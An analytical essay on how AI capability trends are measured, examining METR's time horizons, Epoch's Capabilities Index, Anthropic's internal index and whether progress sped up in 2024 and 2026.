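The paper's second model treats ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. If one technology levels off just as another starts to grow quickly, the product can look exponential for years. Growth then stops unless there is another breakthrough. This model put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026 and matched METR's trend until July 2026, when that trend would have reached about six hours. Reasoning could at most double the horizon after its midpoint, and the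 basic model had little left to add, which implies a ceiling of around 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had roughly that horizon months before July, and by November the best models were far beyond it.

The paper presented both curves as plausible alternatives, not firm forecasts. It was correct that a good exponential fit could not rule out a plateau. Successive waves of progress also remain possible, because a new breakthrough can always postpone the plateau, but for the same reason the idea doesn't clearly predict when progress will slow.

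### When equal steps are not equal

METR's logarithmic scale rests on the assumption that every doubling is an equally large step. Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

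The best models crossed this easy stretch just when progress seemed to speed up. In the revised data, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. Some of the 2024 speed-up may therefore come from the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models. But the tasks can't explain all of it, because the horizon still doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, well above the easy stretch.

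Small changes in raw success can also become large changes in the horizon. If 228 tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, doubling a model's horizon would take only about 14 more successes, or 6 percentage points. The effect is even stronger if a task consists of many steps and one error ruins it. With a chance *p* of getting each step right, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

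log 0.5 / log *p*.

If a model completes each step with 99% reliability and its errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising reliability by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, doubles that length to 138 steps. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even when reliability rises more and more slowly.

Very long time horizons are a poor measure of steady progress. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task that people can do, at least half the time, would have an infinite horizon. If AI ever reaches that point, the line on METR's chart must eventually curve upwards towards infinity, even if the underlying ability improves at a constant pace.

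### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had already argued about scale in a dispute over *emergent abilities*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend. In one example, models scored near zero on three-digit addition until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

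Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and the score counts only answers that are entirely correct. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, the two measures look like this:

| Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
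|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

The left column rises in equal steps, while the right one seems to stay at zero and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the jumps largely turned into gradual improvement. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

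They did not claim that real jumps were impossible. The choice of score explains many jumps, but later work found some that remain when the score is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes and compared them by how well they predicted text. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction improved past a threshold, even when the score was continuous.

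A jump that disappears under partial credit can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits right. But such a jump doesn't show that the model itself improved abruptly, and it gives no reason to expect other abilities to jump at the same time.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its latest estimates in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and warn that they "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

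METR had published its earlier trends by January 2026, so the new level is a fairly clean test of them. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. The table extends each trend by ten months, to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use.

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as published in March 2025 | 212 days | 14 hours |
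| Since 2023, revised | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024, original | 109 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024, revised | 89 days | 53 hours |

A working week, about 40 hours, is between the forecasts of the two trends since 2024 and almost three times the forecast of the old trend. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again and Opus 4.5's true horizon is uncertain. If that horizon was at the top of its interval, about 12 hours, even the old trend would reach 33 hours. Still, the faster trend has now held up on models that nobody could have used to choose it. The doubling time has very probably shortened, from about seven months to about four, although the data do not show whether the change was sudden.

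The speed-up applies mainly to tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

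METR now also uses a second measure, called MCI. In a note of 5 December, it discussed why measures disagree about the most recent progress. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, show a break in the trend, but MCI and the Epoch Capabilities Index do not. As with emergent abilities, a break on one measure need not appear on another. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so better text prediction would not improve every model's task performance equally.

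### What happens when models run out of hard tasks

Longer tasks became necessary because the best models could already do most of the old ones, a problem known as saturation. Once a model succeeds on nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few remaining failures and on how the fitted curve continues beyond the longest tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end is about 12 times the lower. After a year, a trend that doubles every 109 days is only about three times as high as one that doubles every 212 days, so a single saturated estimate is too imprecise to distinguish them. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models share many errors, but the uncertainty is greatest for the newest models, which are the ones that would show a recent change in the trend.

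Saturation can hide a speed-up or make one appear where there is none. Two models that solve almost every task will look similar even if one is far better. But if the fitted curve overestimates success on long tasks, the newest model will seem to have leapt ahead.

Adding harder tasks fixes the ceiling problem but changes the test close to the date in question. METR can rerun older models on the new tasks, as it did in January 2026, but they fail nearly all the long ones, so the results add almost no information about them. With a horizon of 3.5 minutes and a typical curve of success against task length, the first GPT-4 would have less than a 1% chance on an eight-hour task. The estimates for the oldest and newest models therefore depend on largely different tasks, and only the models in between, which fail some of both, can link them.

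## The Epoch Capabilities Index: was there a break in 2024?

METR measures AI progress with its own set of tasks and has to keep adding harder ones. Epoch AI instead combines benchmarks that other people have mostly already built and run. A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong models all score close to 100%. Epoch's index, the ECI, puts easy and hard benchmarks on one long scale, which Epoch used to find that progress almost doubled in speed in April 2024.

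### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The table compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

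| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by searching for the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' scores link their benchmarks. To make these links reliable, Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

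The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so it gives the same result if you add ten points to every model and benchmark, or if you double every *C* and *D* and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the benchmark scores and the assumed shape of the curve.

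A single number can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that requires recognising places in photographs. But for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

### Rebuilding Epoch's test

Epoch AI estimated scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It fitted one straight line to these records, and then two lines joined at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and the date with the smallest squared error was 8 April 2024. Before that date the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and after it by 15.5, a slope ratio of 1.85.

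Epoch reported an AIC of 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the two joined lines, and a BIC of 50.4 and 47.0. It counted the date of the break as a parameter, so the joined lines have four parameters and the straight line has two. Epoch did not report a p-value, but one can work backwards from these scores to an F statistic:

1. The AIC gap is 5.2. The two extra parameters cost the joined lines 4 points, so their fit must have improved by 5.2 + 4 = 9.2.
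2. For lines fitted by least squares, this improvement equals *n* times the logarithm of the ratio of the squared errors. With 17 points, the ratio is e^(9.2/17) = 1.72.
3. The joined lines have three coefficients apart from the date, which leaves 17 − 3 = 14 degrees of freedom. F is therefore (1.72 − 1) × 14, or about 10.

If someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance, F would need to exceed 4.6 to be significant at the 5% level, and an F of 10 would have a p-value of about 0.7%. But Epoch chose the date by searching. For these 17 dates and this search, the threshold rises to roughly 9.4 and the p-value to about 4%, so the break is still significant, but only narrowly.

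Epoch published every model's score, so anyone can repeat the fit. The squared error falls from 237 for the straight line to 138 for the joined lines, which matches the AIC figures. Almost four-fifths of the remaining error comes from the first five models, whose scores are very uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127. The F test assumes that errors are equally large for all models, so its result of 4% is only a rough guide.

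Epoch compared the break with a straight line but not with a smooth acceleration, and said so. The simplest smooth curve is a parabola, whose slope rises by the same amount every year. Adding it to the comparison gives:

| Account | Squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Smooth acceleration | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Slope change on 8 April 2024 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

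If all three models were equally likely beforehand, the BIC scores would imply a 62% probability for the slope change, 27% for smooth acceleration and 11% for steady progress. Some kind of speed-up would then be about eight times as likely as steady progress, but a sudden change would be only about twice as likely as a gradual one.

### Winning 90% of resamples

Epoch also drew 2,000 new series at random from the 17 records, allowing the same model to appear more than once. The joined lines beat the straight line on AIC in 90% of these resamples and on BIC in about 80%. This doesn't mean that the p-value is 10% or 20%, or that there is a 90% probability that the break is real.

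Epoch's resampling shows how much its result depends on particular data points. It doesn't give a p-value, because a p-value is calculated by assuming there was no bend, and all of Epoch's resamples came from data that already had one. For example, suppose eight of ten new models land above an old trend. If each model were equally likely to land above or below it, at least eight would land above 5.5% of the time, so the p-value is 5.5%. If we instead draw new sets of ten from those same results, allowing repeats, most of the models land above the trend in 97% of the sets, because most of the original ten did.

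Even if progress were steady, the joined lines would score better than the straight line on data from these 17 dates up to a third of the time by AIC and about one time in six by BIC.

Resampling is more useful for judging the size of the change. Epoch's 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Even if there was a break and the early scores are sound, the pace of progress could have risen modestly or tripled.

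### The choice of the first model

The ratio also depends heavily on where the series begins. The standard index starts in 2023, but Epoch added older models for this analysis. In the table, only the first model varies, while the scores are always Epoch's published ones and the break is always in early April 2024.

| First model | Records | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | F |
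|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 60 |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 14 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 35 |

The pace after the break hardly changes, while the pace before it varies fourfold. LLaMA-65B is the worst starting point, because GPT-3.5 had scored almost ten points more a year earlier. It would count as a record only because the series began in 2023. Starting with it makes GPT-4's arrival three weeks later look like a burst of progress, which hides the slow year that followed.

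The other rows depend on GPT-4's score. Epoch gives the March 2023 version 125.8 points and the June 2023 version 121.9. If the March version had also scored 121.9, the pace before the break in the last row would be 6.4 points a year instead of 2.7, and the slope ratio would fall from 6.0 to 2.5. The case for a speed-up is better than Epoch's own F of 10 suggests, because the three noisiest early models lower that F. But the data can't support a precise ratio, and "almost twice as fast" is one of several defensible answers.

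### A break before the reasoning models

Epoch noted that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing use of reinforcement learning. But Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break, 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends 24 days before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because a fit made of two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump. If the reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster pace, the fitted line has to steepen before they arrive in order to reach their level. Trends that Epoch AI published in a September 2026 update show how large this effect could be. The line fitted to record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line fitted to non-reasoning models rises by 6. On the day the first reasoning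 models came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months earlier. If the two lines had to meet, a fit to data like these could easily put the break in April.

The 17 records do not rule out a break in September either. Moving the break to 12 September raises the squared error from 138 to 159, which makes that date about a third as likely as the best one. The release of the first reasoning models is a reason to choose that date independently of the scores, so the test needs less correction for searching across dates. The F-statistic is 6.9, with a p-value of about 2% if nobody chose the date by looking at the scores. When Epoch applied the same method to METR's time horizons, the best date was in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%.

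The non-reasoning models are a bigger problem for the explanation. In the September 2026 data, their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5, a rate of about 11 points a year. So progress in models without reasoning seems to have sped up in the spring of 2024 too. Either something else changed around then, or GPT-4's score is too high and makes the year before look slower than it was.

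GPT-4 has a similar effect on the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Without it, the non-reasoning line rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the reasoning line is only 1.3 times as steep instead of 2.2 times. The gap between the lines in September 2024 is still almost 5 points. The data therefore support a jump better than they support a change in pace, although Epoch's headline is about the change in pace.

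### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues had tested the method on simulated data before Epoch applied it to the index. They wanted an early warning in case AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In a typical simulation, they spread 600 models evenly over ten years, gave each a capability based on a steady trend plus noise, and doubled the trend's pace from the start of 2027. They then created 30 benchmarks that became harder at a constant rate, and tested each model on a quarter of them. The method had to recover the capabilities, find the records and estimate the date of the break from the resulting scores alone.

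At moderate noise, the method took two to three months to detect the doubling. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up had surprisingly little effect, and the method detected a quadrupling only slightly sooner than a doubling.

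The method's false-alarm rate of 38% makes an alarm hard to interpret. Even if the method never misses a doubling, an alarm raises a 10% chance of a doubling in a given period to only 23%, and a 50% chance to 72%. Ho and colleagues called their detection rule *ad hoc* and suggested borrowing better ones from time-series statistics.

By its own standard, the method did not detect an acceleration in 2024. It found a break in the real scores in April 2024, but the slope ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2. When the researchers added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. The simulations contained only sudden changes, and Epoch AI acknowledged in its summary of the work that real accelerations may be more continuous and would need other methods.

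### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI made a broader comparison in April 2026. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. To each it fitted eight curves:

- a straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with one break, if BIC favoured a break
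- five smooth curves, from one that barely speeds up to one that becomes infinite on a particular date.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores, which is fairer than judging them by how well they match the scores used to fit them. A curve that fits noise too closely will predict badly, so this method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and used it to predict the following six months, a horizon it had chosen before the comparison. It then added one more AI model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated the process. It also dropped single AI models to see whether a different curve predicted best, and counted every curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

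The straight line did poorly on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, where separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also improved roughly two to three times as fast. Because this approach groups AI systems by type instead of searching for a break date, it avoids some of the problems of the earlier test. But Epoch already knew the history when it chose the two categories, and it warned that they are not cleanly separated. Companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

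WeirdML showed no speed-up, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggested this was because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies had not trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The comparison makes steady progress an unlikely explanation for the three measures that sped up, but it doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Several smooth curves did about as well as the separate lines on each measure. A smooth curve can adjust to a sudden jump within a few models, and after that its six-month forecasts may differ little from those of a straight line with a new slope.

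Later scores could in principle show whether the pace changed once or is rising gradually, since after a single change it should have stayed constant from late 2024 on. The parabola fitted to the 17 records implies that the pace rises by 2.6 points a year every year. In the September 2026 scores, the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 also give an estimate of 2.6, but with a standard error of 2.5. That is only about one standard error from zero, so the new scores are consistent with either a constant or a rising pace.

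### Benchmarks that arrived with the break

The three measures that speed up at about the same time overlap too much to count as three separate confirmations. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, a set of mock olympiad problems, and the hardest part of the MATH benchmark, all of which are also part of the ECI. The three measures rank many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. That agreement is reassuring if both track something real, but it also means that the second measure adds less new information than an unrelated one would.

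A more serious objection is that the measures may share an error in how they put easy and hard tests on the same scale. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out after 8 April 2024, the first just three days later. None came out in the four months before. Older models are rated mainly on the older benchmarks and recent models on the newer ones, which often test long calculations or multi-step programming. The formula used to convert between old and new benchmarks is based on the assumption that they all follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. If that assumption is wrong, the second half of the scale could be stretched compared with the first. For example, if models gained a steady 10 points a year but the newer benchmarks exaggerated gains by half, the index would rise by 10 points a year and then by 15.

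METR's time horizon joins short tasks to long ones, and the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones at about the same time, so it could contain a similar distortion. WeirdML is a single benchmark, with nothing to join, and it shows no speed-up. That result is expected under both the objection and Epoch's explanation about training, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Ho and colleagues ran three checks that address some of these objections. They repeated their analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, and the overall pace barely changed. The median was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted unseen scores about as well. Finally, to check whether companies were training for particular tests, they compared benchmarks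 on which companies publish results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored only slightly higher on the benchmarks with published company results, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These checks make it less likely that the rise in the index comes from a few odd benchmarks. They are less informative about the bend, because randomly dropping benchmarks leaves the same mixture of old and new ones, and the reported result is the average pace over the whole period. A better test would run models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones to distinguish all the models. For now, the agreement between the measures is decent evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up, because METR used different tasks and timed people to measure their difficulty. It is weaker evidence that progress in general capability sped up, and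 it adds little to what each measure shows about when the speed-up began.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and a possible second break

The record has risen quickly since Epoch's September 2026 update, when Claude Fable 5 held it at 162.5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By November, Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 169. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch scored it at 174.

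The September update included a forecast, so nobody could have adjusted the trend to fit Fable 5.2. That makes this a cleaner test than the search for the 2024 break. The forecast for 9 November was about 168 points on the trend line, with a 90% interval for the next record of 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the interval.

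How surprising Fable 5.2's score is depends on which errors are included. The 13 earlier reasoning records lie very close to their trend line. Their scatter alone would give a 90% interval of about 165.4 to 170.4, and Fable 5.2 would be far outside it. Epoch's interval is wider because it also includes errors in the scores. Part of that uncertainty is about how far the scale stretches above its fixed point at 150, and more stretch would raise both the trend and Fable 5.2's score. The right interval for this comparison is therefore probably wider than the first and narrower than Epoch's.

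Other changes also make the result less certain. In November, Epoch changed how it estimates the scores, which shifted those of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points, from 166 to 169, which is half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of progress.

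A higher score also doesn't guarantee a similar gain in useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Fable 5.2 may well be a real departure from the trend, but one model isn't enough to establish a second break. Epoch called its score "just one data point". So far, a level shift, a slope change and an unusually good model would all look the same. If the pace had risen from 14 to 20 points a year, the new trend would be only three points above the old one after six months, whereas Fable 5.2 is six points above it. Telling a faster pace from a single jump would take about a year of further records.

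## Claude Mythos Preview: one model above the trend

Seven months before Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, landed well above a trend line. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public because it was unusually good at exploiting flaws in software. In the accompanying *System Card* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The range is wide because almost all the evidence for a change came from one new model.

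### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. To watch for this, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It applies the same kind of formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link Epoch's data to Anthropic's, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

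Anthropic took the best-scoring setting of each record-setting Claude model and, like Epoch, compared the slopes before and after a break to get a slope ratio. It calculated the ratio with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best date. The table shows the breaks that gave the lowest and highest ratios.

| Break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
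|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

To check the result, Anthropic recalculated the ratio with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release, using only the data available at the time. This second check is a good one, because a method that finds a break at every new release would be useless. But Anthropic published no figures from either check, and its descriptions of the results don't quite agree. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in one passage, but says in the conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method.

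Anthropic acknowledged that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had large error bars. It also acknowledged that a different but equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score, and that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

### Seven months of progress divided by two

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. The line's slope is the gain in score divided by those 61 days. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the line would have been about half as steep.

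Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a more useful comparison in its system card for Opus 4.7. A straight line through the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

If the two lines have to meet at Opus 4.6, the slope ratio follows directly from this lead:

slope ratio = 1 + months ahead of the trend / months since the break.

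For Mythos Preview, this gives 1 + 5.1/2.0, or about 3.6. The model represented 7.1 months of progress at the old pace but arrived after two months. The table shows what the ratio would have been if the same score had arrived on other dates.

| Date | Months since Opus 4.6 | Months ahead of trend | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0.6 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| 7 April (actual) | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
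| 7 June | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 August | 6.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The first date is when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model. Using it exaggerates the ratio, since Opus 4.6 was presumably also in internal use before its release. But release dates depend on safety reviews and business plans as well as on research, and a delay of a few weeks changes the ratio a lot. So does a small error in the score, since each additional point for Mythos Preview adds 0.44 to the ratio.

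The ratio also makes every departure from the trend look like a change of pace. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, the ratio measures little more than how soon the jump followed the previous release. The lead in points or months is a better summary because it isn't divided by the short gap between releases.

### Testing a single new point

If the trend is fitted as two lines that meet at Opus 4.6, only Mythos Preview lies beyond the break, so the second line can always pass through it exactly. Testing for a break there therefore means testing whether Mythos Preview is unusually far from the line through the earlier models. Chow's 1960 paper covered this case, and climate scientists used the same test for the heat of 2023.

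A new point can miss the line for two reasons. Individual models scatter around the trend, and the trend itself is uncertain because it comes from only a few models. If *s* is the typical scatter, the standard error of a prediction at time *x* is

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²),

where *n* is the number of earlier models, *xᵢ* are their dates and *x̄* is the average date. With eight evenly spaced models and a ninth at the same interval, the square root is 1.27. Eight points and a fitted line leave six degrees of freedom, for which the two-sided 5% threshold is 2.45 standard errors. The ninth model is therefore unusual if it misses the line by more than

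2.45 × 1.27 × *s* = 3.1*s*.

Mythos Preview's 5.8 points pass this test if the scatter is below about 1.9 points.

| Scatter around the line | Miss needed for significance | p-value for 5.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.1 points | 0.4% |
| 1.5 points | 4.7 points | 2% |
| 2 points | 6.2 points | 6% |
| 3 points | 9.3 points | 18% |

Anthropic described its historical trend as steady but did not publish how far its models scatter around it. On the public index, record-setting reasoning models scatter by about 1.1 points around their trend line. If Claude models scatter by the same amount on the AECI, the p-value for Mythos Preview is about 0.6%.

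That figure needs correcting for the number of releases examined. The scatter around a line is meaningful only with at least three models, so the fourth to eighth models could each have been tested in the same way, and people would have noticed if any had stood out. With six tests in all, the chance of at least one result as extreme as 0.6% is about 3.5%, and the scatter has to be below 1.2 points for Mythos Preview to count as unusual.

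The test also assumes that the newest score is as accurate as the earlier ones, although Mythos Preview had few benchmarks at its level. The 95% intervals that Anthropic later published for similar models extend about 4 points to either side, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. Adding this to the uncertainty of the prediction puts Mythos Preview 2.4 standard errors above the line, which is borderline even before the correction for six releases.

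Anthropic's intervals may also be too narrow. They come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with entirely new ones. For a simple average, they vary half as much. If the same is true of the AECI, Mythos Preview's standard error is about 4 points and its lead is unremarkable. This probably overstates the uncertainty in the lead, because changing the benchmarks would move neighbouring models' scores in the same direction, and the shifts would partly cancel out.

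The score alone is decent but not conclusive evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend, and it is even weaker evidence of a lasting change of pace. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed when Opus 4.6 came out, the next model, two months later, would have been only 2.3 points above the old trend line. With a scatter of 1.1 or 1.2 points, the test would detect a lead that small about one time in four. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points was too large for such a doubling, so a jump is the more natural explanation.

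### The models that followed

Anthropic has since released several more models, whose scores can help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting speed-up or a fluke. After a one-off jump, later models would stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the pace had doubled from Mythos Preview onwards, the gap would have grown to about 12 points by September. If Mythos Preview's score had been a fluke, later models should have fallen back towards the line.

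Anthropic published the scores in the table in its system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Position against the old trend | Score in Opus 5's card | Score in Mythos 5.1's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 5.8 points above | – | – |
| Opus 4.7, April | 1.0 above | – | – |
| Opus 4.8, May | on trend | – | – |
| Mythos 5, June | above | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) |
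| Opus 5, summer | above | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1, September | above, by a similar margin | – | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) |

Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds new models and tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable. On the same version of the index, Mythos 5.1 scores 1.3 points higher than Opus 5, but comparing the scores from each model's own card makes it look slightly worse. The recalculation lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points and Opus 5's by 1.4, both more than the differences between the models.

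Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more in September than Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June. The old pace would have produced a gain of 3 to 4 points over that period, and double that pace would have produced 6 to 8. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". It had reached a similar verdict on Opus 5, but called the picture inconclusive at that point.

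The September conclusion fits the published scores best. But the intervals are wide, and two models three months apart are weak evidence about the rate of progress.

Anthropic left Opus 4.7 and 4.8 out of the slope ratio because they scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not extend the frontier, but they are still useful evidence. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was almost exactly on the old trend, so whatever raised Mythos Preview above the trend did not raise all of Anthropic's models above it.

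Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos was above the trend because it was a larger model, and that Opus 4.7 showed how much of the gain came from size. A larger class of model would produce a level shift, since a company can only introduce it once. Opus 5 is harder to explain by size, because it was as far above the trend but is considerably cheaper than the Mythos-class model Fable 5. Anthropic may have found a way to get similar results from a smaller model, but we can't tell how from the AECI.

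The index may also be running out of hard tests. When most benchmarks are too easy for a model, they can rule out a low score but not a high one. The September intervals fit this pattern because they extend further above the scores than below them. Mythos 5.1's interval, for example, extends 7.0 points above its score and 3.8 points below it. Scores at the top of the AECI could therefore flatten even if models were still improving, which weakens the case against a lasting speed-up.

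The choice of benchmarks also matters at this level. On the AECI, Opus 5 scored 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5. On Epoch's public index, according to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 159 and Fable 5 scored 161. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the gap between the two models changes by almost 3 points from one index to the other, which is about half of Mythos Preview's lead.

### A larger lead in hacking

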